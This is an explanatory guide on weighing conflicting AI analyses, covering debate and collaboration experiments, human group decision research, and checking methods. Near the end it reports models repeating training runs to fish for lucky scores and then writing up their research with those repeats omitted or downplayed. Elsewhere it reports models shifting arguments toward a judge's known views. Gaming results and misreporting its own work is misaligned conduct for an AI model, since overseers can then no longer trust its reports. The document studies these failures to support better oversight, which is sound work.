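*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports a similar result with small models that marked answers as right or wrong. Groups of three gave separate verdicts, then criticized each other's and revised their own for up to five rounds. No group beat its best member, and the best group of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. The judges had an answer key, so they had little to discuss. The researchers suggest that a confident wrong verdict could persuade a model that had been right to change its own. The judges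 argued among themselves, with no separate debaters, so the result is more a warning about AI committees than about debate before a judge.

### Cooperating instead of competing

Debaters argue to win, and the strongest argument for a wrong answer may well obscure the weak point that a judge needs to see. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models try to find the right answer together. Each model reads the other's argument, identifies the decisive point, and keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model judges the result.

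The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models had disagreed and one had been right. The table gives averages over two pairs of advisers, two judges and three sets of questions.

| What the judge had to go on | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Each model's arguments, written separately | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

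Collaboration beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations. Debate did poorly even by the low standard of picking one of the two advisers at random, which would have been right half the time. It also did worse than giving the judge two separate sets of arguments, which is roughly what the retailer's managers already have.

Always following the stronger adviser, with no discussion or judge, would have been right 64.6% of the time. A team could do this if it had good records of each model's past accuracy.

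The judge contributed little to the collaborative result. The models almost always ended up agreeing, and the judge accepted their shared answer more than 99% of the time. In roughly a third of cases, they agreed on a wrong answer even though one of them had started with the right one. A manager who saw only the final answer would see that the models agreed and have no reason to suspect a problem. Agreement gave the same false reassurance in Gao and Xiao's experiment, where AI analysts copied one another's methods. A team that has models collaborate should therefore keep their original analyses.

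Results also varied between pairs of models. Collaboration beat debate by 21 points for one pair and by only four for the other. On the hardest questions, judges were right only 38% of the time with the second pair's discussions, against 57% with separate arguments. With more capable judges, debate beat collaboration by about three points for that pair. A manager who can follow a technical argument might therefore learn more from watching two models disagree than from reading the answer they agreed on.

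### Using debate on the retailer's analyses

In most of these experiments, one of the two answers was correct, but an organization's two analyses may both be wrong. That can't happen when the choice is between "extend the cut" and "don't extend it", but it can with two estimates of the extra profit or two plans for a rollout. If a judge picks the right side 70% of the time when there is one, and both analyses are wrong on 20% of questions, the judge will be right on only 56% of questions (0.8 × 70%). Letting the judge answer "neither" would help, and so would Elasky and colleagues' format, in which the judge decides whether a single proposal is correct.

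The retailer also has three analyses, and a debate has only two sides. A knockout tournament could handle all three, but the order of the matches would affect the result. Suppose the three analyses give different answers and the judge picks the right side 70% of the time. A correct analysis has a 49% chance of winning the tournament if it starts in the first match, because it has to win twice, and a 70% chance if it goes straight to the final. Since A and B make the same recommendation for the same reason, the retailer could hold a single debate between A and C.

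But a one-against-one debate hides how the other models voted. If nine analyses favored the cut and one opposed it, the judge would still see two debaters with equal space. That is fair to a lone dissenter who is right, but it throws away information when the nine made independent errors. The team can put the information back by treating the verdict as one more vote. Take the earlier example in which C's track record made it 4 to 1 more likely to be right than A and B. If a judge who is right 70% of the time sides with A, the odds in C's favor fall to 4 ÷ 2.33, or 1.7 to 1, and C still has a 63% chance of being right. (This assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the models' errors, which is doubtful if the judge is also an AI model.)

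Debaters in most experiments argue for whichever answer the researchers assign, like a devil's advocate in a meeting, so they disagree even when the answer is obvious. A and C, however, disagree because their models reached different conclusions, which is a sign of a mistake or a fork.

Assigning sides may also affect how well each model argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the answers that four models gave consistently to 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model then argued both for and against its own answers before an AI judge. All four won more often when they argued for their own answers. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own answer as clearer and more relevant.

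These questions have no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the judge chose well. The judge also picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, so its own leanings probably mattered more than the arguments. Still, if the retailer told C's model to argue for the price cut, it might get a polished case that is less persuasive than A's original one, and the managers could mistake that difference in persuasiveness for evidence about coffee.

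When the researchers let models choose their own sides and described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own answer, the model often argued for the judge's side. Similarly, if a retailer's prompt mentions that the managers like the price cut, every model may choose to defend it. The team should therefore leave the managers' opinions out of the prompt and have each model defend the analysis it has already written.

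When one debater could read the other's argument before replying in the same round, the AI judge favored the second speaker in all but one pairing. If A and C exchange critiques, each should write its critique before seeing the other's.

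## How groups discuss conflicting analyses

After reading the analyses or watching two models debate, the retailer's managers will probably meet to decide. Discussion may not make their decision more accurate, even though each manager can correct the others' mistakes. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate they had just judged, the participants became more confident but no more accurate. Research on human groups, most of it older than language models, suggests that one reason is that groups spend much of their time discussing what everyone already knows.

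### Facts that only one person knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. All three had four bad points. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

In another 38 groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. The four students had different pairs, so together they had the complete list, and they had read in the instructions that their information might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, where the group's combined facts favor the best option but each member's share favors a worse one.

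Discussion mostly strengthened the views students already held. In the groups where everyone's information favored B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. Students also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, although most of them had read those points before the meeting. Seven of the 38 groups chose A, but in all seven, at least two members had preferred A from the start.

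Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012, all of human groups without AI. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew (a correlation of 0.56), as Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* The share of the discussion spent on those facts was more weakly correlated with decision quality (0.25), so mentioning every fact once may help more than discussing a few at length.

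### Three managers with three reports

AI analyses can easily create a hidden profile if the managers divide up the reading. Suppose the retailer is choosing between two coffee suppliers, North and South, and each of three managers reads a report from a different model. All three reports list South's strengths, which are on its website. Each report also lists two of North's strengths that are missing from the others.

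| Manager | South's strengths in the report | North's strengths in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | price, capacity, delivery speed | taste tests, few late shipments |
| 2 | price, capacity, delivery speed | sound finances, small minimum order |
| 3 | price, capacity, delivery speed | fixed price for two years, second warehouse |
| All three together | 3 strengths | 6 strengths |

If all nine strengths matter equally, North is the better supplier. But each manager has read three points for South and two for North, so all three would vote for South. Their unanimous vote would make the support for South look stronger than it is, because all three votes rest on the same three facts.

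A meeting might not fix this. If each manager has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know will come up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. On average, the managers will hear 2.0 of South's three strengths and 1.8 of North's six, so the discussion will sound fairly balanced.

Each manager starts with two of North's strengths and learns an average of 1.2 more from the others (4 × 0.3). That makes 3.2 strengths for North and 3 for South, almost a tie. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. If the managers bring up North's strengths only 20% of the time, each ends up knowing an average of 2.8 of them, and South still looks better.

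The student groups had to rely on memory, but the retailer's facts are in files. A colleague could merge the three reports into one list of claims and mark those that appear in only one report, like C's claim about the closed rival. A model could draft the list, but someone should check it against the originals, since a summary can easily drop a point that only one report makes. Better still, every manager could read all three reports.

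Some simple changes have also helped human groups. Nicholson and colleagues cite experiments in which groups shared more information and made better decisions when members knew who had information about what, or when they had to rank all the options. A group's beliefs about its task may matter too. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery. Groups that believed the clues were sufficient to identify the culprit did so more often than groups that thought they could only make a judgment.

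### Facts before preferences

Groups may miss the best option even when every fact is shared. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information, then the record of a discussion that contained all the information. Nobody could withhold a fact or press for an early vote, yet people hardly ever found the best option. They had already formed a preference and judged new facts partly by whether those facts supported it. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that this habit alone would make almost half of groups fail even if they exchanged everything.

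Hearing what other people prefer makes the problem worse. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) gave some participants the invented preferences of supposed fellow members. Only 28% of them found the best option, compared with 61% of those who heard no preferences. Hearing the preferences made people pay less attention to the facts that followed. Among face-to-face groups, 40% found the best option when they exchanged facts first, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first.

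Most meetings seem to use the worse order, with preferences before facts. Mojzisch told the BPS Research Digest that 90% of group discussions start with members saying what they prefer. The retailer's managers could avoid this by recording their views privately, then going through the merged list of claims before anyone reveals a view. This takes almost no effort, though 60% of the groups that started with facts still failed.

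### Written rounds and the Delphi method

A group can also keep its members apart while they form their judgments. In the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, people exchange views in writing and without names:

1. Each member privately writes an estimate, usually with reasons.
2. A coordinator sends everyone a summary, such as the median, the range and the main reasons.
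3. Each member privately revises the estimate.
4. The group repeats this until the answers settle, and the final median becomes the group's answer.

In 1999, Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method, all with human groups. Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate estimates in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five, less accurate in one, and tied in two. These counts don't measure the size of the gains, and Delphi procedures varied a lot between studies.

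Because the estimates are anonymous, a junior manager's figure gets the same hearing as a director's. But the group can miss a decisive fact if the coordinator sends only numbers. Suppose four managers expect the price cut to add about $100,000 a year, and a fifth, who knows about the closed rival, expects it to lose money. The median stays near $100,000, and the fifth manager learns only that everyone else disagrees. The coordinator therefore has to send everyone's reasons too. Given Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's results, it may be wise to send the reasons one round before the numbers, though that order is untested in Delphi groups.

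### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Managers who mostly agree can have someone argue against them. In *devil's advocacy*, one member attacks the proposed plan and the group revises it until it survives the criticism. In *dialectical inquiry*, part of the group builds an alternative plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate which assumptions to keep. For the retailer, a devil's advocate would look for weaknesses in A's case for the price cut. In a dialectical inquiry, part of the group would assume that the rival's closure caused the extra sales and work out what the company should do in that case.

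In a 1986 experiment using business cases, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking. Both procedures led to better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decision more readily and were more willing to work together again. Schwenk pooled the research in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy worked better than giving people an expert's report with no criticism. The results for dialectical inquiry were too mixed to show the same advantage.

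In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups with free discussion, but had more personal friction. They warn that this friction may make the decision harder to carry out, and that the benefit of devil's advocacy may be smaller when the facts are more deeply hidden. Assigning every member a side doesn't clearly improve decisions. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which each of three members had to argue for a different candidate. The groups shared more of their separate facts but did not decide any better.

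People may discount an objection if they know the speaker is playing a part. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in 2001 by comparing three versions of a devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed. The real dissenter led groups to produce more and better solutions than any of the role-players did. The experiment measured the solutions people thought of, so it doesn't show that real dissent would help them pick the correct answer from a fixed list.

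Research on a task with a correct answer supports the same conclusion. *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups that began with different preferences did better even when all of those preferences were wrong, and better still when one member favored the right candidate. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no such benefit. Groups divided between two wrong candidates chose the right one 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that mostly favored one wrong candidate. But there were only 17 groups of the first kind and 21 of the second, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

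If one of the retailer's managers finds C convincing, that manager should present it. If none does, an assigned critic is better than no critic. The group can also criticize its own plan without assigning a critic. Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that their hiring decision had gone badly wrong, explain why and reconsider it. This improved both the exchange of information and the decision. The exercise resembles the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists the causes.

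### Experiments with AI in the meeting

A model could do some of this work, such as drawing out quiet members or arguing against the majority. The two largest experiments used hidden profiles and had different results.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five people each chose a city for a sporting event in a ten-minute text chat. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds. The facilitator had no facts about the cities and was there to get everyone to contribute and to keep track of the pros and cons.

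GPT-4o got people to share more information. Groups it helped mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, and every member contributed a new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of unassisted groups. But 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of unassisted groups and 30% of groups with a human facilitator. These differences in choice were not statistically significant.

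The groups mostly failed after they had shared the facts. Alsobay and colleagues scored each good fact a group mentioned as +1 and each bad one as −1, then added up the scores for each city. By that count, the best city was ahead in 63% of the groups that GPT-4o facilitated, nearly three times the share that chose it. Every member's own information had favored the same wrong city, and facts about that city were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about the best one. A tally on a shared screen would have shown groups when their choice didn't match the count, though a group could reasonably decide that some facts matter more than others.

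*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI facilitation improved decisions in an experiment where 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a university post. GPT-5 read each new message and scored how useful it would be to summarize, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It stepped in only when one of these scored above 70 out of 100. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately. It didn't know the candidates' ratings.

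| Condition | Groups in which all three members chose the right candidate | Facts about the right candidate shared, out of six that only one member knew |
|---|---|---|
| No facilitation | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| Private messages | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

Better use of the facts may not explain all of this large gain. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the AI as without it. The AI may therefore have turned some two-to-one votes for the right candidate into unanimous ones. Groups with private messages gained just as much as the others but did not share significantly more facts than unaided groups, which fits that explanation. Córdova and colleagues suggest instead that the private messages may have helped people act on the facts they did hear.

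The task was also easier than the choice of city. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so one person in each group had reason to favor the right one from the start. *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* found that groups did best in this situation. The studies also used different models and timing, and only Córdova and colleagues had the AI play devil's advocate, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

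An AI devil's advocate can also challenge the AI advice a group receives. In a 2024 experiment, Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave groups a recommendation from one AI model and had a language model argue against either the recommendation or the group's majority. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The retailer could have a language model argue against whichever analysis its managers are about to accept.

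Differences in rank make it harder to disagree, and AI may not remove that difficulty. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one version, the AI regularly posted its own counterarguments, usually as questions, which improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In the other version, the junior could also send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

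Lee and colleagues expected that hiding the source of a junior's idea would protect the junior. It didn't, possibly because juniors had to watch the group discuss, or dismiss, their idea as a machine's. In the interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), by contrast, a junior felt less alone with an AI devil's advocate, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the extra effort was pointless if the decision stayed the same. Lee and colleagues studied how people felt and took part, but not whether either version led to better decisions.

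### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often face reports that support different explanations. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop them from settling on a favorite and looking only for evidence that supports it. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favor.

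If C's figures are right, a table for the coffee trial could look like this:

| Evidence | Only the price cut raised sales | Only the rival's closure raised sales | Both raised sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial stores sold 12% more than similar stores | fits | fits | fits |
| Sales rose about 30% in the five stores near the rival, far more than elsewhere | contradicts | fits | fits |
| Sales still rose 6% in the other fifteen stores | fits | contradicts | fits |

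The top row is the main evidence in A and B, but it fits all three explanations, so it can't help the managers choose between them. The table is useful for revealing this, but it also has weaknesses. "Both" wins partly because a broader explanation is harder to contradict, and a fact described differently in two rows counts twice.

Controlled tests, all of people working without AI, give the method little support. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem whose correct probabilities were known. Those trained in the method didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that the method reduced their bias towards a favored explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In an earlier test by Lehner and colleagues (2008), the method reduced that bias only among people with no experience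 in intelligence analysis.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), who may have studied the same 50 analysts, found that those using the method were better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate overall. A statistical correction worked much better: adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61%. The retailer could still use the table to find which facts separate the explanations, but it shouldn't treat the winning column as the answer.

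### Answering for the decision

Managers may think harder if they know they will have to defend their choice. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that it helps only under certain conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and how people reached their decision. People who know what the audience wants tend to agree with it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for justifications.

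If a manager learns that the board wants an explanation only after reading analysis A and announcing support for the price cut, the manager will probably just write a better defense of A. Accountability may also do little to help a group pool facts that are scattered among its members. Nicholson and colleagues cite a hidden-profile experiment in which having to answer to an outside audience improved neither the exchange of information nor the decision.

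In several early experiments, judging people on their process worked better than judging them on their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reported in 1996 that people who expected to explain how they made their judgments gave more realistic probabilities, while accountability for outcomes brought no benefit. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found more mixed results in a longer test, in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge. Holding forecasters accountable for both gave some of each benefit.

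Forecasters get many results, so luck evens out. A manager who decides on one price cut gets a single result, perhaps after a year. Suppose a careful manager's decisions succeed 70% of the time and a careless one's 50%. One success multiplies the odds that the manager was careful by only 1.4 (0.7 ÷ 0.5). The board can score results across many smaller decisions, but it has to judge a single large one mainly by the process used to make it.

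Process accountability is nearly useless if it only requires managers to justify their choice, because an AI model can write a polished justification of any choice in a minute. A board would learn more by asking what the managers checked, which analysis they rejected and why, and what would have changed their minds. Managers who never examined the analyses will find those questions harder to answer, at least in person.

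### When the person who ordered the analysis also judges it

The manager who orders an analysis often has a stake in the answer. If the retailer's coffee buyer proposed the price cut, ran the trial and commissioned the three reports, choosing C would mean admitting that the idea had failed. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students divided research money between parts of a company and then learned how their choice had turned out. When a choice went badly, students who had made it themselves gave more money to the part they had chosen than students who had inherited the choice.

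This is a reason to give the decision to someone who neither proposed the plan nor ordered the analyses. But the buyer knows the most about coffee and will have to make the plan work. A decision-maker from another department might miss a problem the buyer would spot, or care less about the result. The buyer can still supply facts and answer questions without having the final say.

In a small company, the buyer may be the only person with the authority to decide, but a colleague with no stake in the price cut can write the question, collect the analyses and list the claims on which they differ. That colleague can also rule on factual disputes, such as whether the rival closed. The buyer then decides, but has to accept those rulings and should record the reasons for rejecting any analysis.

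Setting a target in advance makes it harder for the buyer to defend a failing plan. Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that people put less money into a failing choice when they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. They also put in less when they expected to be judged on how they decided. This gives the coffee buyer another reason to write down the 11% break-even rise in volume before the trial.

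## Checking the point on which the analyses divide

The retailer's managers may do better to find the claim on which the three analyses disagree and check it. They could vote on the analyses, stage a debate and hold a well-run meeting without anyone looking at the sales records. Checking takes longer than voting, so they first need to work out which of the many claims is worth checking.

### Finding the decisive point

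A team can find it in four steps:

1. List the claims in each analysis, including the steps that lead from the figures to the recommendation.
2. Mark the claims on which the analyses differ, and those that only one of them makes.
3. Change one of these claims at a time and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the claim isn't worth checking.
4. Check the claims that remain, cheapest first, against data, an outside source or a small trial.

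A, B and C agree that the trial stores sold 12% more coffee at a price 10% lower. They differ in two ways. A and B count units while C counts revenue, and only C separates out the five stores near the closed rival. That gives four possible results:

| | All 20 stores | The fifteen stores away from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | +12% | +6% |
| Revenue | +0.8% | −4.6% |

The managers have to decide whether to count units or revenue before they check whether the rival closed. A manager who counts units would extend the price cut either way, so the closure matters only to one who counts revenue.

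No sales record can show which measure is right, because both describe the trial correctly. The managers have to ask what the price cut is for. If it is meant to raise profit, neither measure will do, and the decisive point becomes something that all three analyses leave out: what the coffee costs the retailer. Suppose a pack sold for $10 before the cut and costs the retailer $6. For every 100 packs the stores used to sell, the profit is:

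- before the cut: 100 × $4 = $400
- after the cut, if volume rose 12%: 112 × $3 = $336
- after the cut, if volume rose 6%: 106 × $3 = $318

The cut loses money either way. Volume would have to rise by a third to break even, and a 12% rise would be enough only if a pack cost the retailer less than about 67 cents. Checking a supplier's invoice could therefore settle more than the phone call about the rival. Comparing the analyses would not have revealed this, because all three leave out the pack's cost. A team should also ask whether the decision depends on anything that none of its analyses mentions.

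The coffee buyer might reply that cheap coffee attracts shoppers who buy other things. The decision would then depend on that claim, which till receipts can test. To make up the missing $64, each of the 12 extra packs would have to bring in $5.33 of profit from other goods. If volume rose only 6%, each of the six extra packs would have to bring in $13.67, which is much less plausible, so the phone call is now worth making.

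### Comparing the reasoning where it splits

An AI judge can also focus on the points where analyses diverge. Yang, Li and colleagues tested such a system, AgentAuditor, in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). The system splits each model's reasoning into short steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree. Where the tree branches, a judge model reads the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch, then follows the better-supported branch. It repeats this at each later split until it reaches an answer.

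In one example, several models worked on a word problem about pizza. One line of reasoning mixed up the quantities for different pizza sizes, and another counted a person called Kate who wasn't in the problem. Mistakes like these are easy to miss in a page of fluent reasoning, and probably easier to see beside a version without them.

The table compares three ways of choosing an answer. The first column shows averages across four tests and four ways of organizing the models. The other two columns cover GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

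| Method | Average accuracy | Right when the majority was right | Right when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge reads every answer in full | 55.8% | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 59.5% | 97.3% | 65.4% |

Reading everything was no better than counting votes, and it used 1,762 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question, compared with 973 for AgentAuditor. Having a model solve the problem again from scratch recovered only 34.7% of the correct answers that the majority had outvoted. On harder competition problems, AgentAuditor recovered 82% of such answers. But majority voting was right on fewer than a fifth of those problems, so the 82% figure may rest on very few cases.

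At the GSM8K rates, the method overturns 2.7% of correct majorities and recovers 65.4% of correct answers that were outvoted. It therefore helps overall only if there is at least one outvoted correct answer for every 24 correct majorities (65.4 ÷ 2.7).

Yang and Li's team used small open models, and their strongest one gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points over majority voting on GSM8K. When every model follows the same wrong reasoning, there are no branches to compare. The team also trained the judge on problems with known answers so that it wouldn't favor a branch just because more models had taken it. A company without such training data could hide from its judge how many models took each branch, though the team didn't test this.

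### Running every defensible version

The retailer's two forks give four results, which fit in a small table. A longer statistical analysis can have dozens of forks and far too many combinations to try by hand. Gao and Xiao built a framework in which AI agents run them, and tried it on ten published studies from a management journal. After one agent has reproduced the published result from the original data, four others take over:

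1. The first lists the forks. It proposed between 138 and 266 options per study, and had to link each one to a variable or file that exists.
2. The second rules on whether each option is valid and chooses the test of statistical significance. It does this before any result exists, so it can't favor the options that lead to a particular answer.
3. The third writes a script that runs the approved combinations, usually between 100 and 250 of them.
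4. The fourth checks the script against the approved list and the data. If it finds a serious error, the script goes back to the third agent.

No agent checks its own work. The second agent rejected 281 of the 1,857 options. The fourth found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy, and 41 other major ones. For example, one agent had presented an invalid procedure as a randomization test. Another had built a test that was supposed to find nothing when no effect existed, but had let the real effect influence it. Gao and Xiao say that both errors would have produced plausible numbers. The median cost per study was $56, and the median working time was 3.2 hours.

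The ten studies produced 1,755 estimates. The table shows how many agreed with the published direction, and how many were also statistically significant.

| Study | Same direction | Same direction and significant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | effect half as large without unsuitable control variables |
| B | 72% | 9% | significance depends on the test |
| C | 95% | 3% | significance depends on the test |
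| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | little |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | data cover only a selected group |
| E | 22% | 0% | comparison group includes cases that had already had the treatment |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | little |
| F, secondary result | 68% | 20% | depends on how the treatment enters the model |
| G | 95% | 17% | depends on data cleaning and the test |
| H | 77% | 0% | significance depends on the test |
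| I | 64% | 10% | an earlier trend explains much of the effect |
| J | 93% | 47% | apparent effect before the treatment began |

In study A, the disagreement came mostly from one choice, how to define the outcome. The conclusion held in 58% of the estimates that used the published definition and in 2% of those that used an alternative. All the estimates pointed in the same direction, so the choice affects whether the result is statistically convincing but not the direction of the effect. A reader who doubts the conclusion can skip the other choices and consider which definition makes more sense.

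The published articles said little about most of the choices that mattered. Five of the ten also gave a specific reassurance that proved false when checked against the study's own data. One said that a stricter way of calculating significance made no difference, but none of its main results stayed significant under it. When researchers had explained a choice, the agents' results often supported it. If AI analyses are like these articles, a manager should be most suspicious of the choices that a report does not explain.

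The percentages don't measure how likely a conclusion is to be true. Study J looks fairly strong at 47%, but 90 of its 91 significant estimates also showed an effect before the treatment. The equivalent in the coffee trial would be sales in the trial stores rising before the price fell. A low percentage can also mean only that the study had too little data.

The results also depend on the model. Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the overall verdict was the same on six of the ten studies. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. On study H, for example, none of the estimates from the first set of agents supported the conclusion, but 38% did with GPT-5.6 Sol's choice of test. On study I, GPT-5.6 Sol's list of forks left out adjusting for the earlier trend, and the share of estimates supporting the conclusion rose from 10%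 to 46%. Every missing fork that Gao and Xiao noticed made the conclusion look stronger than it should, so they recommend combining lists of forks from several models.

The framework's false-alarm rate is also unknown, because nobody knows the true answers to the ten studies and only five of the studies were chosen at random. A more basic limit for the retailer is that the framework can vary only what is in the files. It would have compared units with revenue, but if the sales data doesn't mention the rival, no agent would have had a reason to leave out those five stores.

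### Mapping the choices in many analyses

A team that already has dozens of analyses can instead extract the forks from them. *ForkSCOPE* describes a system that does this by reading the code. The researchers applied it to 223 analyses of the soccer red-card data, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. It found 3,946 decisions and grouped them into 317 forks. Two options belong to the same fork if a competent analyst couldn't do both in one script. For example, an analyst could either drop players who have no skin-tone rating or fill in the missing ratings.

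Only 17 of the 317 forks were *pivotal*, meaning at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and really divided there. A reviewer could start with those 17. But the choices made at them predicted only about 26% of the variance in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. Nobody assigned those choices at random, so a choice associated with a result didn't necessarily cause it.

The map is fairly stable for the forks that many analyses reach. Repeated runs found between 281 and 317 forks, but all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again when the researchers rebuilt the map from scratch. The whole exercise cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis. The software shows where analyses divide but deliberately hides which way each option pushes the result, which makes it harder for a reviewer with a preferred answer to pick the options that produce it.

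From the written reports alone, the system could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. A manager who compares only the reports, and not the code, will therefore miss some of the decisions on which the analyses differ.

### Checking files instead of descriptions

A report can also mislead by omission, even when every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a better way of training AI models. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method brought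 no improvement.

The models' write-ups made their research look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using them.

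This was one task, so it can't show how often models exaggerate, but it does show why a checker needs the log of every run. Someone who opened only the file behind the best score would have found that score there and had no way to see that it was luck. The same problem arises when a manager orders ten analyses and shows the board only one.

The check should therefore use *artifacts*, meaning things that someone other than the model can inspect, such as data files, code, logs and invoices. Asking the model whether it did the work properly is a poor alternative, since models can defend a wrong answer when challenged. Gao and Xiao's agents could not pass a check by stating that they had finished a task, and every number in the final report had to come directly from a script. For the retailer's analyses, the artifacts might be:

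- for "volume rose 12%", the sales data and a script that produces the figure from it
- for "the rival closed for refurbishment", a dated notice, or the word of the manager at the nearest store
- for "nothing else affected sales", a record of what the model searched for and what it found

The last claim is the hardest to check. A search log can show that the model never looked for local events, but even a thorough log can't prove that there were none.

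### What a check is worth

A check is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the retailer is considering a larger step, buying a coffee roastery, with a 60% chance of gaining $10 million and a 40% chance of losing $8 million. Buying without a check would gain an average of $2.8 million (0.6 × $10 million − 0.4 × $8 million).

Now suppose a test is right 80% of the time, whether the deal is good or bad, and the retailer buys only if the result is favorable. The test helps when it stops a bad deal and hurts when it stops a good one:

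- losses avoided: 0.4 × 0.8 × $8 million = $2.56 million
- gains missed: 0.6 × 0.2 × $10 million = $1.20 million
- value of the test: $2.56 million − $1.20 million = $1.36 million

The retailer should pay up to $1.36 million for this test, including the cost of any delay. A perfect test would be worth $3.2 million, so no check is worth more than that. A test that is right 65% of the time is worth nothing, because the deal would still have a positive average value after an unfavorable result and the retailer should buy either way.

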